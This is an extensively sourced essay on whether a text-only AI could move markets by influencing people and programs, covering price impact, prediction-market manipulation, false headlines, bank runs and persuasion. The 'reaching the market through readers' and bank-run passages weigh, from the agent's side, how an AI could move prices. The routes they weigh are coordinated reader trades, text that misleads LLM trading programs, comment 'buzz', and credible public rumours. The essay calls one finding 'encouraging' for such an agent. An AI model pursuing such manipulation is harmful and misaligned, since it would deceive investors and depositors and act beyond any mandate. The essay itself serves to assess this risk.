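An AI that only writes text cannot trade, so it can affect a price only by influencing people or programs that do. Its effect on a market therefore depends on how much their trades can move prices.

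### The square-root law

Price impact is the average price change that a trade of a given size causes. Large investors usually split a purchase into many small orders over minutes or days, and researchers measure the change from the first order to the last. Tóth, Lempérière and colleagues (2011), in *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets*, report that studies of very different markets and trading styles found much the same rule, the square-root law:

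I = Y s √(Q/V)

Here, I is the price impact, s is the daily volatility (the size of a typical day's price movement), Q is the amount the investor trades, V is the total amount traded in a day, and Y is a constant near 1.

Suppose a share has a daily volatility of 2 percent and people trade $100 million of it a day. A company's total value is typically about 200 times its daily trading, so this one would be worth $20 billion. With Y equal to 1, the law gives these results:

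| Amount bought | Share of the day's volume | Average price rise | Rise in the company's value per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% | $400 |
| $1 million | 1% | 0.2% | $40 |
| $10 million | 10% | 0.63% | $13 |

Small trades therefore move the price the most per share, and moving it ten times as far takes a hundred times as much money. To move it by 2 percent, a buyer would have to trade as much as everyone else does in a day, but researchers have mostly tested the law on purchases of up to about a tenth of that.

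The buyer also knows beforehand that the purchase will push the price up, and such certainty about direction is rare among small pushes to human systems. But other people's trades move the price much more. Even the $1 million purchase shifts it by a tenth of a typical day's movement. If daily price changes follow a bell curve and the impact lasts until the market closes, the price will end the day higher 54 percent of the time instead of 50. For the $10,000 purchase, the figure is 50.4 percent.

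Tóth and his colleagues explain the law by the offers that people have in mind but have not yet placed. Few of these are close to the current price, because anyone willing to sell at that price has probably done so already. Suppose the number of shares on offer grows in proportion to the distance from the current price, at a rate b. A buyer who raises the price by Δ must then buy all the shares offered along the way, which comes to

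Q = bΔ²/2

Raising the price twice as far therefore takes four times as many shares.

### Evidence from Tokyo

Earlier studies disagreed about whether impact grows as the square root of the amount traded, which is the amount raised to the power 0.5, with estimates of the power ranging from 0.4 to 0.7. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, settled the question for one large market by examining every account that traded the more active shares on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over eight years. Across 2,299 sets of data, the average power was 0.489. The same method also gave 0.489 on artificial data in which the power was exactly 0.5, so the small shortfall comes from the method. The average value of Y was 0.84.

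Economists have traditionally explained price impact by information. If buyers often know something good about a company, other traders should raise their prices when they see somebody buying. Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025), in *The "double" square-root law*, tested this with the Tokyo data by randomly reassigning the traders' identities among the real orders, then treating the orders under each false identity as one investor's plan. These imaginary investors had no plan or private knowledge, but their trades followed the same law as real investors' trades. Maitrier and colleagues conclude that the impact is essentially mechanical.

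However, the shuffled orders were still real, and many of the traders who placed them may have been reacting to the same news. A more direct test is to trade at random. In *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis*, Bouchaud (2022) reports that his investment firm did this in 2010 and 2011, and that its random trades had a short-term impact indistinguishable from that of its ordinary trades. The firm did not publish the experiment in detail, but the result supports the view that a trade can move a price even when the trader has no information about the asset.

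Researchers still disagree about why the law holds. Bonart (2026), in *Diffusive in plain sight*, derives it from the near unpredictability of price changes. In this account, other traders remove any regular pattern that an investor's orders would leave in the price, so the investor's effect accumulates like a random walk, whose typical distance from its starting point grows as the square root of the number of steps. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, object that other traders could do this only if they could tell which anonymous orders came from the same investor. They also point out that the argument should fail for an isolated purchase made long after the investor's previous one, yet the data they know of show no breakdown of the law in such cases.

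### How long the impact lasts

The impact of a trade starts to fade almost at once. Maitrier and colleagues found that the effect of a single order declines in proportion to the inverse square root of time, so it halves when the elapsed time quadruples. They suggest that the dealers who fill an order pass the shares among themselves until they reach an investor who wants to hold the opposite position for longer. The price has to move far enough to attract that investor, and then drifts back.

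How much of the impact lasts is less certain. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth describe it decaying towards zero. *Exactly solvable model for the diffusive price-dynamics paradox* (2026) assumes, based on earlier measurements, that about a third of the peak impact is permanent. According to *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026), some theories predict two thirds, but measurements vary. The $1 million purchase that raised the price by 0.2 percent might therefore leave a lasting rise of 0.13 percent or none at all.

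A trader who wants to keep a price high must therefore keep buying. Other traders can counteract this by selling when the price looks too high to them, even if they have no plan to oppose the buyer.

### Money flowing into the whole market

The law describes trades in a single share over hours or days. *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2020) estimated the longer-term effect of money flowing into the stock market as a whole, and found that each dollar invested raises the market's total value by about $5. Standard theories predict only 5 to 10 cents, because investors should sell shares and buy bonds as soon as shares become slightly too expensive.

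Gabaix and Koijen's explanation is that many large funds are not free to do this. Suppose the funds that own all the shares have $80 in shares and $20 in bonds, and their rules require them to keep 80 percent in shares. Savers then move another $1 from bonds into these funds, which try to spend 80 cents of it on shares. Nobody else has shares to sell, so the funds are left with $21 outside shares. They meet their rules again only when the price has risen enough to make their shares worth $84. Trying to buy 80 cents' worth of shares has raised the total value of shares by $4, five times the amount the funds tried to spend.

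Real investors are not all so constrained, and the estimate is hard to check because prices and purchases affect each other. Gabaix and Koijen therefore looked for changes in the holdings of particular groups of investors that were unrelated to events affecting everyone. *Granular Instrumental Variables* (Hahn, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that one of Gabaix and Koijen's published methods can fail to identify the effect. Hahn and colleagues' own method gave about $5 for twelve groups of American investors, but a statistical test rejected the assumption that all twelve respond to prices in the same way. For the six largest groups, which own more than 97 percent of the shares, the test did not reject this assumption, and the estimate was about $9.

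Other critics doubt the whole approach. Van Binsbergen, David and Opp (2026) argue in *How (Not) to Identify Demand Elasticities in Dynamic Asset Markets* that common methods of measuring how investors respond to prices are severely biased when the price changes they rely on are lasting or predictable. Fuchs, Fukuda and Neuhann (2026) go further, arguing that such measurements always reflect the assumptions of the model behind them. The true figure could therefore be far from $5, but Hahn and colleagues' results do not support the few cents that standard theories predict.

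Estimates for single companies are lower. Chaudhry, in *van Binsbergen David Opp (2026) MFA Discussion*, reports that several studies found that buying 1 percent of a company's shares raises their price by about 2 percent. Bouchaud expects each dollar spent to produce a lasting increase of about a dollar in the company's value. This is compatible with the much larger figures in the table above, because most of the immediate impact fades.

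Small sums cannot steer a national stock market, even with a multiplier of five. Raising a $50 trillion market by 1 percent would still take about $100 billion. No single trader is likely to spend that much to move the market, but millions of savers could move that amount if they all changed their minds at once.

### Two experiments with false bets

To measure how long a manipulated price stays away from its normal level, experimenters have chosen at random which prices to push.

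In an experiment published in 1998, the economist Colin Camerer bet on randomly chosen horses at racetracks and cancelled the bets about 12 minutes later. The odds at these tracks depend on how much money people have bet on each horse, so a large bet makes a horse look more popular. The effect of Camerer's bets on the betting had disappeared within about 20 minutes.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) got a very different result in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* A prediction market lets people trade shares that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents on a one-dollar share suggests a 60 percent chance. Rasooly and Rozzi used 817 markets on the website Manifold, where people traded in a currency they could convert into charity donations. They bought enough shares to raise the price by 5 percentage points in some randomly chosen markets, lowered it by 5 points in others, and left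 the rest alone.

Right after the trades, the average gap between the raised and lowered markets was 10 points. It fell to about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. Other traders therefore undid about a quarter of the manipulation in the first week, but less than half of it in two months.

Several differences could explain why Camerer's bets had no lasting effect on the odds. He took his money back, while Rasooly and Rozzi left theirs in the market. On Manifold, a computer program sets the prices, and a price stays the same until someone makes another trade. Horse races also happen so often that experienced bettors may largely agree on what the odds should be, whereas many Manifold questions were about one-off events such as an election or the course of a war. Traders with little other information may treat the price as evidence and change their own estimates to match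 it.

Rasooly and Rozzi simulated this last possibility. When their imaginary traders ignored the price in forming their opinions, they undid about 40 percent of a push. When the traders believed whatever the price suggested, they undid none of it. Real markets also resisted better when people had another source of information or were trading actively:

| Feature of the market | Share of the gap gone after a week, with the feature | Without it |
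|---|---|---|
| The forecasting site Metaculus had the same question | 47% | 23% |
| Somebody had traded in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| It had at least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| It had at least the median number of comments | 31% | 16% |

Only the difference for recent trading was statistically significant at the 5 percent level, though the others were all in the direction the simulations predicted. Most of these markets were also small, with an average of 27 traders when the experimenters placed their bets.

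To test whether real money would make a difference, Rasooly and Rozzi pushed prices in another 110 Manifold markets by 4 points each way, this time using a currency that traders could exchange for dollars. The gap shrank somewhat faster but remained after six days. The trades cost an average of only $15.72 per market.

### Why manipulation can attract its own correction

In a 2009 article, the economists Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued that a manipulator can make a prediction market more accurate. If an event has a 60 percent chance of happening and a manipulator pushes the price to 65 cents, anyone who knows the true chance can expect to make 5 cents on each share they sell at that price. The more money manipulators are willing to lose, the more other traders can earn by finding out the truth. If those traders know that manipulators are present, they will do more research and bet more,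 which may improve the price by more than the manipulation distorts it.

Traders will correct a false price only if the reward is worth their time. Suppose one of the real-money markets started at 50 percent, the true chance, and the experimenters spent the average $15.72 to raise it to 54. Under Manifold's pricing rule, a trader who moved the price back to 50 could expect to earn about 60 cents. Few people would research a question for that, which may help explain why many of the false prices lasted.

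The argument is stronger for markets where people can gain a lot by correcting a mistake. But Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a price change of the same size might last longer in a very large prediction market, though nobody has tested this. Other traders would have to spend more to reverse it, and they might assume that anyone who spent so much to move the price knew something.

### The flash crash of 2010

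Prices normally recover after falling too far because some traders start buying. On 6 May 2010, this failed to happen for a few minutes in the United States. According to the American market regulators' report, an investment fund had begun to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts whose value follows a share index. The fund's program was set to sell an amount equal to 9 percent of recent trading volume, whatever the price.

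High-speed traders bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them to one another. This raised trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Other buyers withdrew, and share indices fell by 5 to 6 percent within minutes. An exchange then automatically paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the market soon recovered most of the loss.

The crash shows how trading rules can amplify a sale, but it is weak evidence that anyone can steer a market this way. The original sale was one of the largest of the year, and the fund was trying to protect itself against losses, not to cause a crash. The low prices lasted only a few minutes, and exchanges later cancelled many of the most extreme trades.

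Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, worries that AI traders could keep damping weak for longer. People who cannot understand why a price has fallen may be afraid to buy, since it could fall further before it recovers. Trading halts have helped in past crashes by giving people time to work out what happened, but he warns that AI traders could learn to exploit them, for example by triggering one to shut out their rivals. He presents this as a danger to prepare for and does not estimate how likely it is.

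### Trading programs that learn

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied trading programs that learned by trial and error in a simulated market. Nobody told the programs to cooperate or gave them a way to communicate. They still learned to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would, which kept their profits high.

This happened in two ways. When prices clearly reflected what the programs were doing, each program learned that trading too much would make a rival retaliate. When prices were too noisy to show this, the programs all wrongly learned from a few unlucky losses to avoid aggressive trading, and they never tried it often enough to discover that it was profitable.

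Brunnermeier adds that AI traders who coordinate in this way could also push a price up together and then sell, even if none of them is large enough to stand out. This would be cheapest in markets with little trading, where even small orders move the price. However, how much AI traders coordinate depends on the type of program. He cites a 2025 study by Anand and colleagues in which traders based on large language models coordinated less and behaved less predictably than simple trial-and-error learners.

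The Bank of England warned more directly in April 2025 that trading models might learn that they make more money in periods of market stress, and might then act to make such periods more likely. A model could do this just by learning that certain trades tend to precede profitable turmoil, without understanding the economy. The Bank did not report a case of this happening.

AI traders could also make a crash worse without learning to cooperate, simply by making the same mistake at the same time. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, model a market in which AI systems receive similar signals and their predictions affect the prices they later learn from. If each dollar of losses leads to another r dollars of losses, the total is

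1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

Meng and Chen estimate from the reported holdings of 10,957 American investment institutions that AI traders' signals have a correlation of about 0.6. They put r between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make losses in extreme events 18 to 54 percent larger.

These percentages come from the model, not from a comparison of actual crashes. Meng and Chen also inferred how many institutions use AI partly from how similar the institutions' holdings had become, but holdings can converge for other reasons, such as the popularity of a few large companies. They accept that AI can make prices more accurate when fewer institutions use it, the systems differ more, or the systems' predictions have less effect on prices. In their model, similar signals alone do not amplify losses.

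### Reaching the market through readers

A trade can move a price even if it doesn't come from an expert or a large investor, which is the most encouraging finding for a text-only agent. If a thousand readers each bought $1,000 of the share in the earlier example on the same day, the price would rise by about 0.2 percent, assuming their orders acted like a single investor's. The shuffled orders in Tokyo suggest that this assumption is a reasonable approximation.

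Readers would have to be willing to risk their money and to buy more shares as the effect on the price faded. An agent that gave everyone the same advice could get many people to trade in the same direction, but it would also leave a record that other traders and regulators could read. To adjust its advice, it would need somebody to keep showing it the price.

An AI could also move prices by misleading trading programs that read text. If many of them relied on the same language model, a passage that misled one might mislead the others, and they could trade on it before anyone checked it. However, the finding that traders based on language models behave differently from one another suggests that this would be less reliable than one might expect.

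In a prediction market, an agent could try to change the price by posting comments about the question. Rasooly and Rozzi call this "manipulation through buzz" and suggest testing it in future experiments. Their results do not show whether it would work. Markets with more comments recovered faster from false trades, but this may be because more people were paying attention to them.

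## False headlines, viral essays and bank runs

Nobody knows whether comments can move a prediction market, but false headlines have moved the entire American stock market within minutes. When everyone reads the same alarming news, buyers lower or withdraw their offers, so prices can fall before many shares are traded.

### The false tweet of April 2013

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The post went out at 1:07 p.m. in New York, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013). Between 1:08 and 1:10, the Dow Jones index of 30 large American companies fell 1 percent, from 14,697 to 14,549. It had rebounded by 1:13, according to Silverstein's *Associated Press Twitter Account Suspended after Hacking* (2013). *Social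 Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* reports that the S&P 500, a broader index, briefly lost $136.5 billion in value. The oil price and the yield on government bonds also dipped and recovered.

The Associated Press (2013) announced at 1:12 that the tweet was false, two minutes after prices had stopped falling. The agency's Twitter account had nearly two million followers, but DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* mentions that the story never appeared on its news wire. Its absence there may have made traders suspicious.

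The timing leaves little doubt that the tweet caused the fall. Anyone could also have predicted that news of an attack on the White House would push share prices down. It is less clear who did the selling. Many people suspected trading programs that read Twitter, but *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* warns that this is difficult to establish, because everything happened so fast and the programs' owners keep them secret.

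### The tariff headline of April 2025

On 2 April 2025, President Trump announced tariffs on imports from most of the world, and share prices fell for days. The following Monday they briefly shot up because of a false report that he might suspend the tariffs. Czopek (2025), in *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied*, reconstructed the morning:

| Time in New York | What happened |
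|---|---|
| 8:30 | A Fox News host asks Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, about a 90-day pause. Hassett replies that the president will decide. |
| 10:09 | Share prices start to climb. |
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, an X account with nearly 700 followers, posts that Hassett says Trump is considering a pause for every country except China. |
| 10:13 | "Walter Bloomberg", an anonymous account with 850,000 followers, posts the same claim. |
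| 10:14 | The website ForexLive warns that the source is unclear. At about this time, presenters on the business channel CNBC discuss the claim and a banner on screen repeats it. Reuters then publishes a story based on CNBC's. |
| 10:33 | A CNBC reporter says that the White House has called the claim fake news. |
| 10:38 | A White House account on X also denies it. |

The value of American shares swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18, according to Michigan Public's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs*. The rally ended after the denial, and Reuters withdrew its story.

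Prices had begun to rise two minutes before the first known post, so an account with 700 followers may not have started the $2.4 trillion move. The owner of that account, Hammer Capital, later claimed to have repeated a headline that trading desks were already passing around. Nobody has found where the headline came from. The owner of the Walter Bloomberg account told *The Wall Street Journal* that the market's rise had helped convince them the headline was true. People were therefore treating the price rise as evidence for the claim that was causing it, much as people in an information cascade treat one another's choices as evidence.

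On 9 April, Trump did announce a 90-day pause on some tariffs for every country except China, and the S&P 500 rose by more than 9 percent that day. The false headline had described almost exactly the news investors were hoping for, but its effect lasted less than half an hour.

### The Citrini memo of February 2026

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published a 7,000-word essay on Substack, "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". James van Geelen, the firm's founder, and Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur, wrote it as a memo from June 2028, in which AI has replaced so many office workers that unemployment is above 10 percent and the S&P 500 has fallen by 38 percent. They labelled it a scenario, not a prediction. According to Linas in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before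 the 2008 crisis, shared it with the comment "And you think I'm bearish".

On Monday the Dow fell 822 points, or 1.7 percent, and the S&P 500 fell 1 percent. *Will AI Doom Us All?* (McLean, 2026) puts the loss at about $700 billion, nearly all of it in the first hour of trading, while *AI Disruption Debate Roils Markets and Refocuses Risk* (PYMNTS) puts it at $300 billion. *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down* (DePorre, 2026) calls the memo the primary reason for the selling.

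But investors had other reasons to sell. The Supreme Court had struck down many of Trump's tariffs on Friday, and by Saturday he had announced a new 10 percent global tariff and raised it to 15 percent. On Monday he threatened more tariffs, and the European Union paused its approval of a trade deal. *Stock Market Update* (2026), a summary written after trading closed, reports that shares of companies that import many of their goods, such as Nike and Williams-Sonoma, fell 4 to 6 percent. It also mentions pressure on investment firms after one of them, Blue Owl, restricted withdrawals the week before.

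At midday, CBS News' *Dow slides nearly 800 points as AI and tariff risks rattle investors* explained the fall without mentioning the memo. An analyst it quoted mainly blamed fears about what AI would do to software companies and other industries. The memo may have spread those fears but did not start them. Choe (2026) reported in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* that they had contributed to a 1.6 percent fall in the S&P 500 ten days before the memo appeared. That fall was larger than the one on the day after the memo.

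People can easily credit the memo with too much. IBM's shares fell 13 percent on Monday, their worst day since 2000, and Linas lists the fall among the memo's effects. But Reuters' *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000* (2026) links it to a blog post that the AI company Anthropic published that day. The post claimed that Anthropic's coding tool could help modernize programs written in COBOL, an old language that many banks and governments still run on IBM machines.

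There is better evidence that the memo affected some of the other companies it named. McLean points out that shares in Mastercard, DoorDash and the investment firm Blackstone all fell much further than the market, although the companies seemed to have nothing in common except appearing in the memo. A comparison with similar companies that the memo left out would be more convincing. The memo probably moved those shares, but nobody can say how much of the whole market's fall it caused.

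Its authors did not intend any of this. In an interview in NDTV Profit's *Citrini Founder Shocked His AI Prediction Spurred Stocks Selloff*, van Geelen said he wouldn't have made the essay free if he had expected it to move shares. The firm had not bet against the companies named in the essay. Shah told Bloomberg he had expected only a small reaction, according to DL News.

The worst-hit shares rebounded on Tuesday along with the market. Gouws (2026), in *Technology is rain*, notes that a fund of software shares reached its lowest point on the Monday and had risen more than 10 percent by 19 March.

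### What the cases share, and what they leave out

In 2025 and 2026 investors were already nervous, and the messages were about what worried them. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman argues that the Citrini memo contained no news and could rattle investors only because they were primed for panic. The 2013 tweet fits this pattern less well because the market was calm. Jamaica Observer's *Stocks briefly drop on fake bomb tweet* (2013) reports that shares were up that day and within 1 percent of their record. Still, the Boston Marathon bombing eight days earlier may have made a report of explosions easier to believe.

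All three messages reached investors through people or organizations they trusted. The hackers used a news agency's name, television and Reuters carried the tariff headline, and Burry and then the newspapers spread the memo. A text-only agent can write a false headline as easily as anyone else, but it would find it much harder to get CNBC to broadcast one.

In each case it was easy to guess whether the message would push prices up or down, but hard to predict whether it would move them at all, when, or by how much. Even important true news can take days to move prices. The Chinese AI model R1 came out on 20 January 2025, but share prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after other people had analysed it, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Investors reacted almost immediately to a later Chinese model, Kimi K3.

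These episodes are also famous because they are exceptions. People post startling claims about shares every day, and the ones that don't move prices go unreported. Suppose people post a million such claims a year, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching national television. On average, one a year will get there. A similar claim posted the next day would still have only a one-in-a-million chance, even though the first one's success makes it look easy. If an AI wrote a million such claims, the chance that at least one got through would be about 63 percent, but only if readers and site operators did not learn to ignore it.

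Even false reports that become well known may have very little effect. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread widely on social media. According to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), it caused only a momentary drop in Dow futures, which are bets on the future level of the Dow stock index.

Studies of large collections of messages give a fairer picture than the famous successes do. Fair Observer's *The Hidden Tax of Financial Misinformation* (2026) describes research on investment websites in which about 3 percent of articles were probably fake. Trading volume over the next three days was more than 50 percent higher after fake articles than after real ones. But higher volume does not necessarily mean that prices moved, and the writers of fake articles may have picked shares that people were already trading heavily.

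Another study in the same article covered about 36,000 tweets by 180 prominent cryptocurrency promoters. Prices tended to rise shortly after a promoter mentioned a currency and then drifted down. People who bought after a tweet had lost about 6.5 percent on average by day 30. Promoters with a large following can therefore push a price in a chosen direction fairly regularly, but only for a short time.

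Some AI forecasting systems now read the news, and *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) reports that a single fake article can change their predictions.

### How a sound bank can fail

A bank may not recover from a false alarm the way a share price can. Banks lend most of their depositors' money for years while promising to return it on demand. In 1983 the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed that this arrangement has two possible outcomes, or equilibria, even when the bank's loans are sound.

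Suppose 100 people each deposit $100. The bank invests the $10,000 in a project that doubles the money if left until next year but returns only the original sum if the bank ends it early. The bank promises $128 to anyone who withdraws this year and splits whatever remains among the others next year. It knows that 25 people will need their money early but does not know which ones.

If only those 25 withdraw, the bank pays out $3,200. The remaining $6,800 doubles to $13,600, and each of the other 75 depositors receives about $181. They are glad they waited, so nobody has a reason to change their mind.

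If everyone tries to withdraw this year, the $10,000 runs out after 78 people and the other 22 get nothing. A depositor who expects this does better to rush to the bank too, even though the project is sound and everyone would be better off if the patient depositors waited. The run is also an equilibrium, because no depositor gains by being the only one to wait.

The tipping point is between 56 and 57 withdrawals. If 56 people withdraw, those who wait get about $129, slightly more than the $128 they could have withdrawn this year. If 57 withdraw, those who wait get about $126. A rumour can therefore start a run if it convinces patient depositors that at least 32 of them will withdraw along with the 25 who need the money, even if nobody thinks the bank is in trouble.

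This makes a bank run unusually well suited to steering by small messages, because the amplification is large, the direction of the effect is obvious, and the bank stays closed afterwards. But the model doesn't explain what makes depositors switch from one equilibrium to the other, so it can't be used to predict whether a particular rumour will start a run.

### Why public news gets extra weight

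Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showed in 2002 why people who need to act alike pay so much attention to news that everyone has seen. In their model, each person wants to be close to the truth and also close to what the others do. The weight they give to public news is

a / (a + b(1 − r))

Here a is the precision of the public news, b is the precision of each person's private information, and r, between 0 and 1, is how much people care about matching one another. When r is 0, they weigh the two sources by precision alone.

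Suppose a newspaper values a share at $80, an investor values it at $100 from their own research, and the two estimates are equally precise. An investor who cares only about the truth would give each estimate a weight of 0.5 and settle on $90. If r is 0.8, the weight on the newspaper's estimate rises to 0.83, and the investor settles on about $83.

The investor's best guess of the true value is $90 in both cases. But she knows that other investors have read the newspaper too, whereas their private research may differ from hers. If they all gave the newspaper a weight of 0.5, she would expect their average valuation to be about $85, and she would go down to $86 to be closer to them. The others reason the same way, so she expects them to go lower too, and the process ends at about $83.

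A newspaper can outweigh private research even when it is less precise. If it is only a quarter as precise, someone who cared only about the truth would give it a weight of 0.2. With r at 0.8, the weight rises to 0.56.

After the Citrini memo, the *Financial Times* described a market where blog posts now move shares, "or at least where people think that they do" (quoted in Edwards, 2026, *With his tariff plan in tatters*). If enough traders believe this, they will sell when a gloomy essay spreads, and their selling will make the belief true.

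An agent that wanted to exploit this would need a public message. People who each receive a private warning about a bank don't know that a thousand others have received one too, so they learn little about what the others will do. Viewers who see a banner on television know that thousands of others have just read the same words. The agent would also need some credibility, because *a* is the precision that readers believe the news to have. If they think the news is worthless, they give it no weight, however much they want to act together.

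### Silicon Valley Bank

On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed to raise new capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of its deposits, and regulators closed the bank the day after that. Insurance covered only $250,000 per depositor, which left more than 90 percent of deposits unprotected.

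In *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (2023), J. Anthony Cookson and colleagues found that banks people had discussed more on Twitter before the run lost more of their stock-market value during it, even after accounting for the banks' bond losses and uninsured deposits. The effect was stronger for banks with those weaknesses. However, the researchers measured share prices, not withdrawals, and a study of tweets can't capture the warnings that many depositors received privately from their investors.

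Lawfare reports that the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, found that social media manipulation had influenced whether and how quickly depositors withdrew their money in recent bank runs. The run on Silicon Valley Bank is poor evidence of manipulation, though. The bank had itself announced real losses, so uninsured depositors had good reason to leave even if nobody was trying to frighten them.

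A warning about the bank had also appeared months earlier without starting a run. Van Geelen, who later co-wrote the Citrini memo, posted in late 2022 that he was betting against the bank's shares. Depositors fled only in March, after the bank had announced its loss and they had reason to think others would leave.

Researchers can't rerun that week with different tweets, so some have tried to simulate it. In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026), language models play the depositors. In each round, they see the state of their bank, the previous round's withdrawals and their neighbours' posts, then decide whether to withdraw. *Bank Run, Interrupted* shows simulated depositors a viral panic post followed by various messages from the bank, and compares their answers with those of real people. Such simulations may help a bank choose what to say, though simulated depositors may react differently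 from real ones because they have no savings to lose.

### AI-generated rumours about banks

A 2025 British study suggested that AI could make bank runs very cheap to start. Say No to Disinfo, a research company, and Fenimore Harper, a communications firm, showed bank customers false stories written by AI. According to Tech Monitor, 33.6 percent of the 500 people polled said they were extremely likely to move their money, and 27.2 percent said they were somewhat likely to. Cyprus Mail's *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025) reports the study's estimate that £10 spent on social media adverts could move as much as £1 million of deposits.

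The researchers calculated that 1,000 adverts would lead at least 405 people to withdraw their money, but they did not observe anyone moving money. Counting everyone who answered "extremely likely" and a quarter of those who answered "somewhat likely" gives about the same number. At the average balance of £8,267, 405 withdrawals would total £3.3 million. The researchers raised this to as much as £10.7 million to allow for people sharing the stories.

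Almost every step probably exaggerates the danger. People in a survey read what the researchers give them, while most people scroll past adverts. Saying you would move your money is also much easier than opening another account and doing it. The calculation assumes that those who leave take their whole balance and the bank says nothing in the meantime.

If the top estimate held at any scale, £100,000 of adverts could move £10 billion, and it would be surprising that nobody had done it. The OECD, in *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025), classifies the study as describing a hazard because no such run had happened. The poll shows that many customers find such stories alarming, but how many would act on them is unknown.

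### Insurance, halts and denials

Deposit insurance removes the reason to run. If the government guarantees the $181 in Diamond and Dybvig's example, a patient depositor does best to wait whatever the others do, so a run is no longer an equilibrium and the government pays nothing. The average balance in the British study was about a tenth of the £85,000 that insurance covered at the time, so most customers would have lost nothing by ignoring the rumour, although some may not have known this.

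Deposit insurance doesn't protect money above the limit, as Silicon Valley Bank's customers found. Two days after the bank closed, American authorities promised to protect all its deposits. Fear had already spread to other banks with many uninsured depositors, and one of them, First Republic, failed in early May.

A bank can also stop a run by suspending withdrawals. If the bank in the example closes its counter after 25 people have withdrawn, the others know that $6,800 is still invested and have no reason to panic. But if 30 people turn out to need their money that year, five of them can't withdraw it in time.

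Stock exchanges use trading halts for a similar purpose. A five-second pause helped end the flash crash of 2010, and American exchanges now stop all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day. The 7 percent rule would not have helped in any of the three episodes, because the falls of 2013 and 2026 were much too small to trigger it and it does not apply to rises such as the false rally of 2025.

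A quick denial did more to correct the false tariff headline. A denial is public news too, so people who want to act alike give it the same extra weight as the rumour. It has to come from someone who knows the truth and whom people trust. The White House could deny that it was considering a pause, but it announced one two days later, which may make investors slower to trust its next denial. A bank's denial is even harder to believe, because a bank about to fail would also deny the rumour.

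Denials also work better against facts than against stories. Newmoney's *Πείραμα Musolff* describes a 2026 experiment in which investors read that an analyst had raised the target price for a company's shares, then learned that the analyst had meant a different company. Investors who had read only this fact largely disregarded it after the correction. Those who had also read a short, persuasive account of the company's excellent management still rated the company favourably after learning that the account was about another one.

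The Citrini memo was openly fictional throughout, so officials had nothing to deny, and critics had to argue with its economics instead. The trading firm Citadel Securities published a detailed rebuttal that week. The shares had already begun to recover by that Thursday, when Lichtenberg (2026) reported the rebuttal in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*.

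## Political persuasion and chance events in politics

A false headline can take effect within minutes, but a message meant to win an election has to stay persuasive until people vote, even as opponents argue against it. Campaigns try to manage this by shifting many people slightly. But some of the largest political changes have followed a single small event, such as a careless answer at a press conference. Someone who wanted to steer a country with words could try to persuade the public or look for one remark that would trigger a large change.

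### Campaigns before AI

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, concluded that the best estimate of how much campaign contact and advertising change Americans' choice of candidate in a general election is zero. They pooled 40 field experiments and found an average effect of zero. Their own nine experiments, which increased the evidence about personal contact tenfold, also had an average effect of zero. Campaigns did persuade some people when they contacted them long before the election, but the effect faded before election day.

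An average effect of zero can hide voters who would respond. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) describes how Working America, a canvassing group with ties to the labour movement, ran experiments early in a campaign to find such voters. The groups it identified stayed persuadable until election day. In one state, concentrating on them gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing whom to visit from polls, experience and intuition. The canvassers succeeded because they measured the effect of their first conversations before deciding where to hold the rest.

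Getting people to vote is a different task from changing their minds. In 2012 Robert Bond and colleagues reported an experiment on 61 million American Facebook users during the 2010 congressional elections. Nearly all of them saw a message encouraging them to vote, with pictures of friends who had clicked a button to say they had voted. Small random groups saw either the message without pictures or no message. Voting records showed that the message with pictures raised turnout by about 0.4 percentage points, while the message without pictures made no difference. The researchers estimated that the message with pictures brought 60,000 people to the polls directly and another 280,000 through their friends.

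The message favoured no party. Facebook could have used it to help one side by showing it only to that side's supporters, but someone who only writes posts on the site can't target a message that way.

### Conversations with language models

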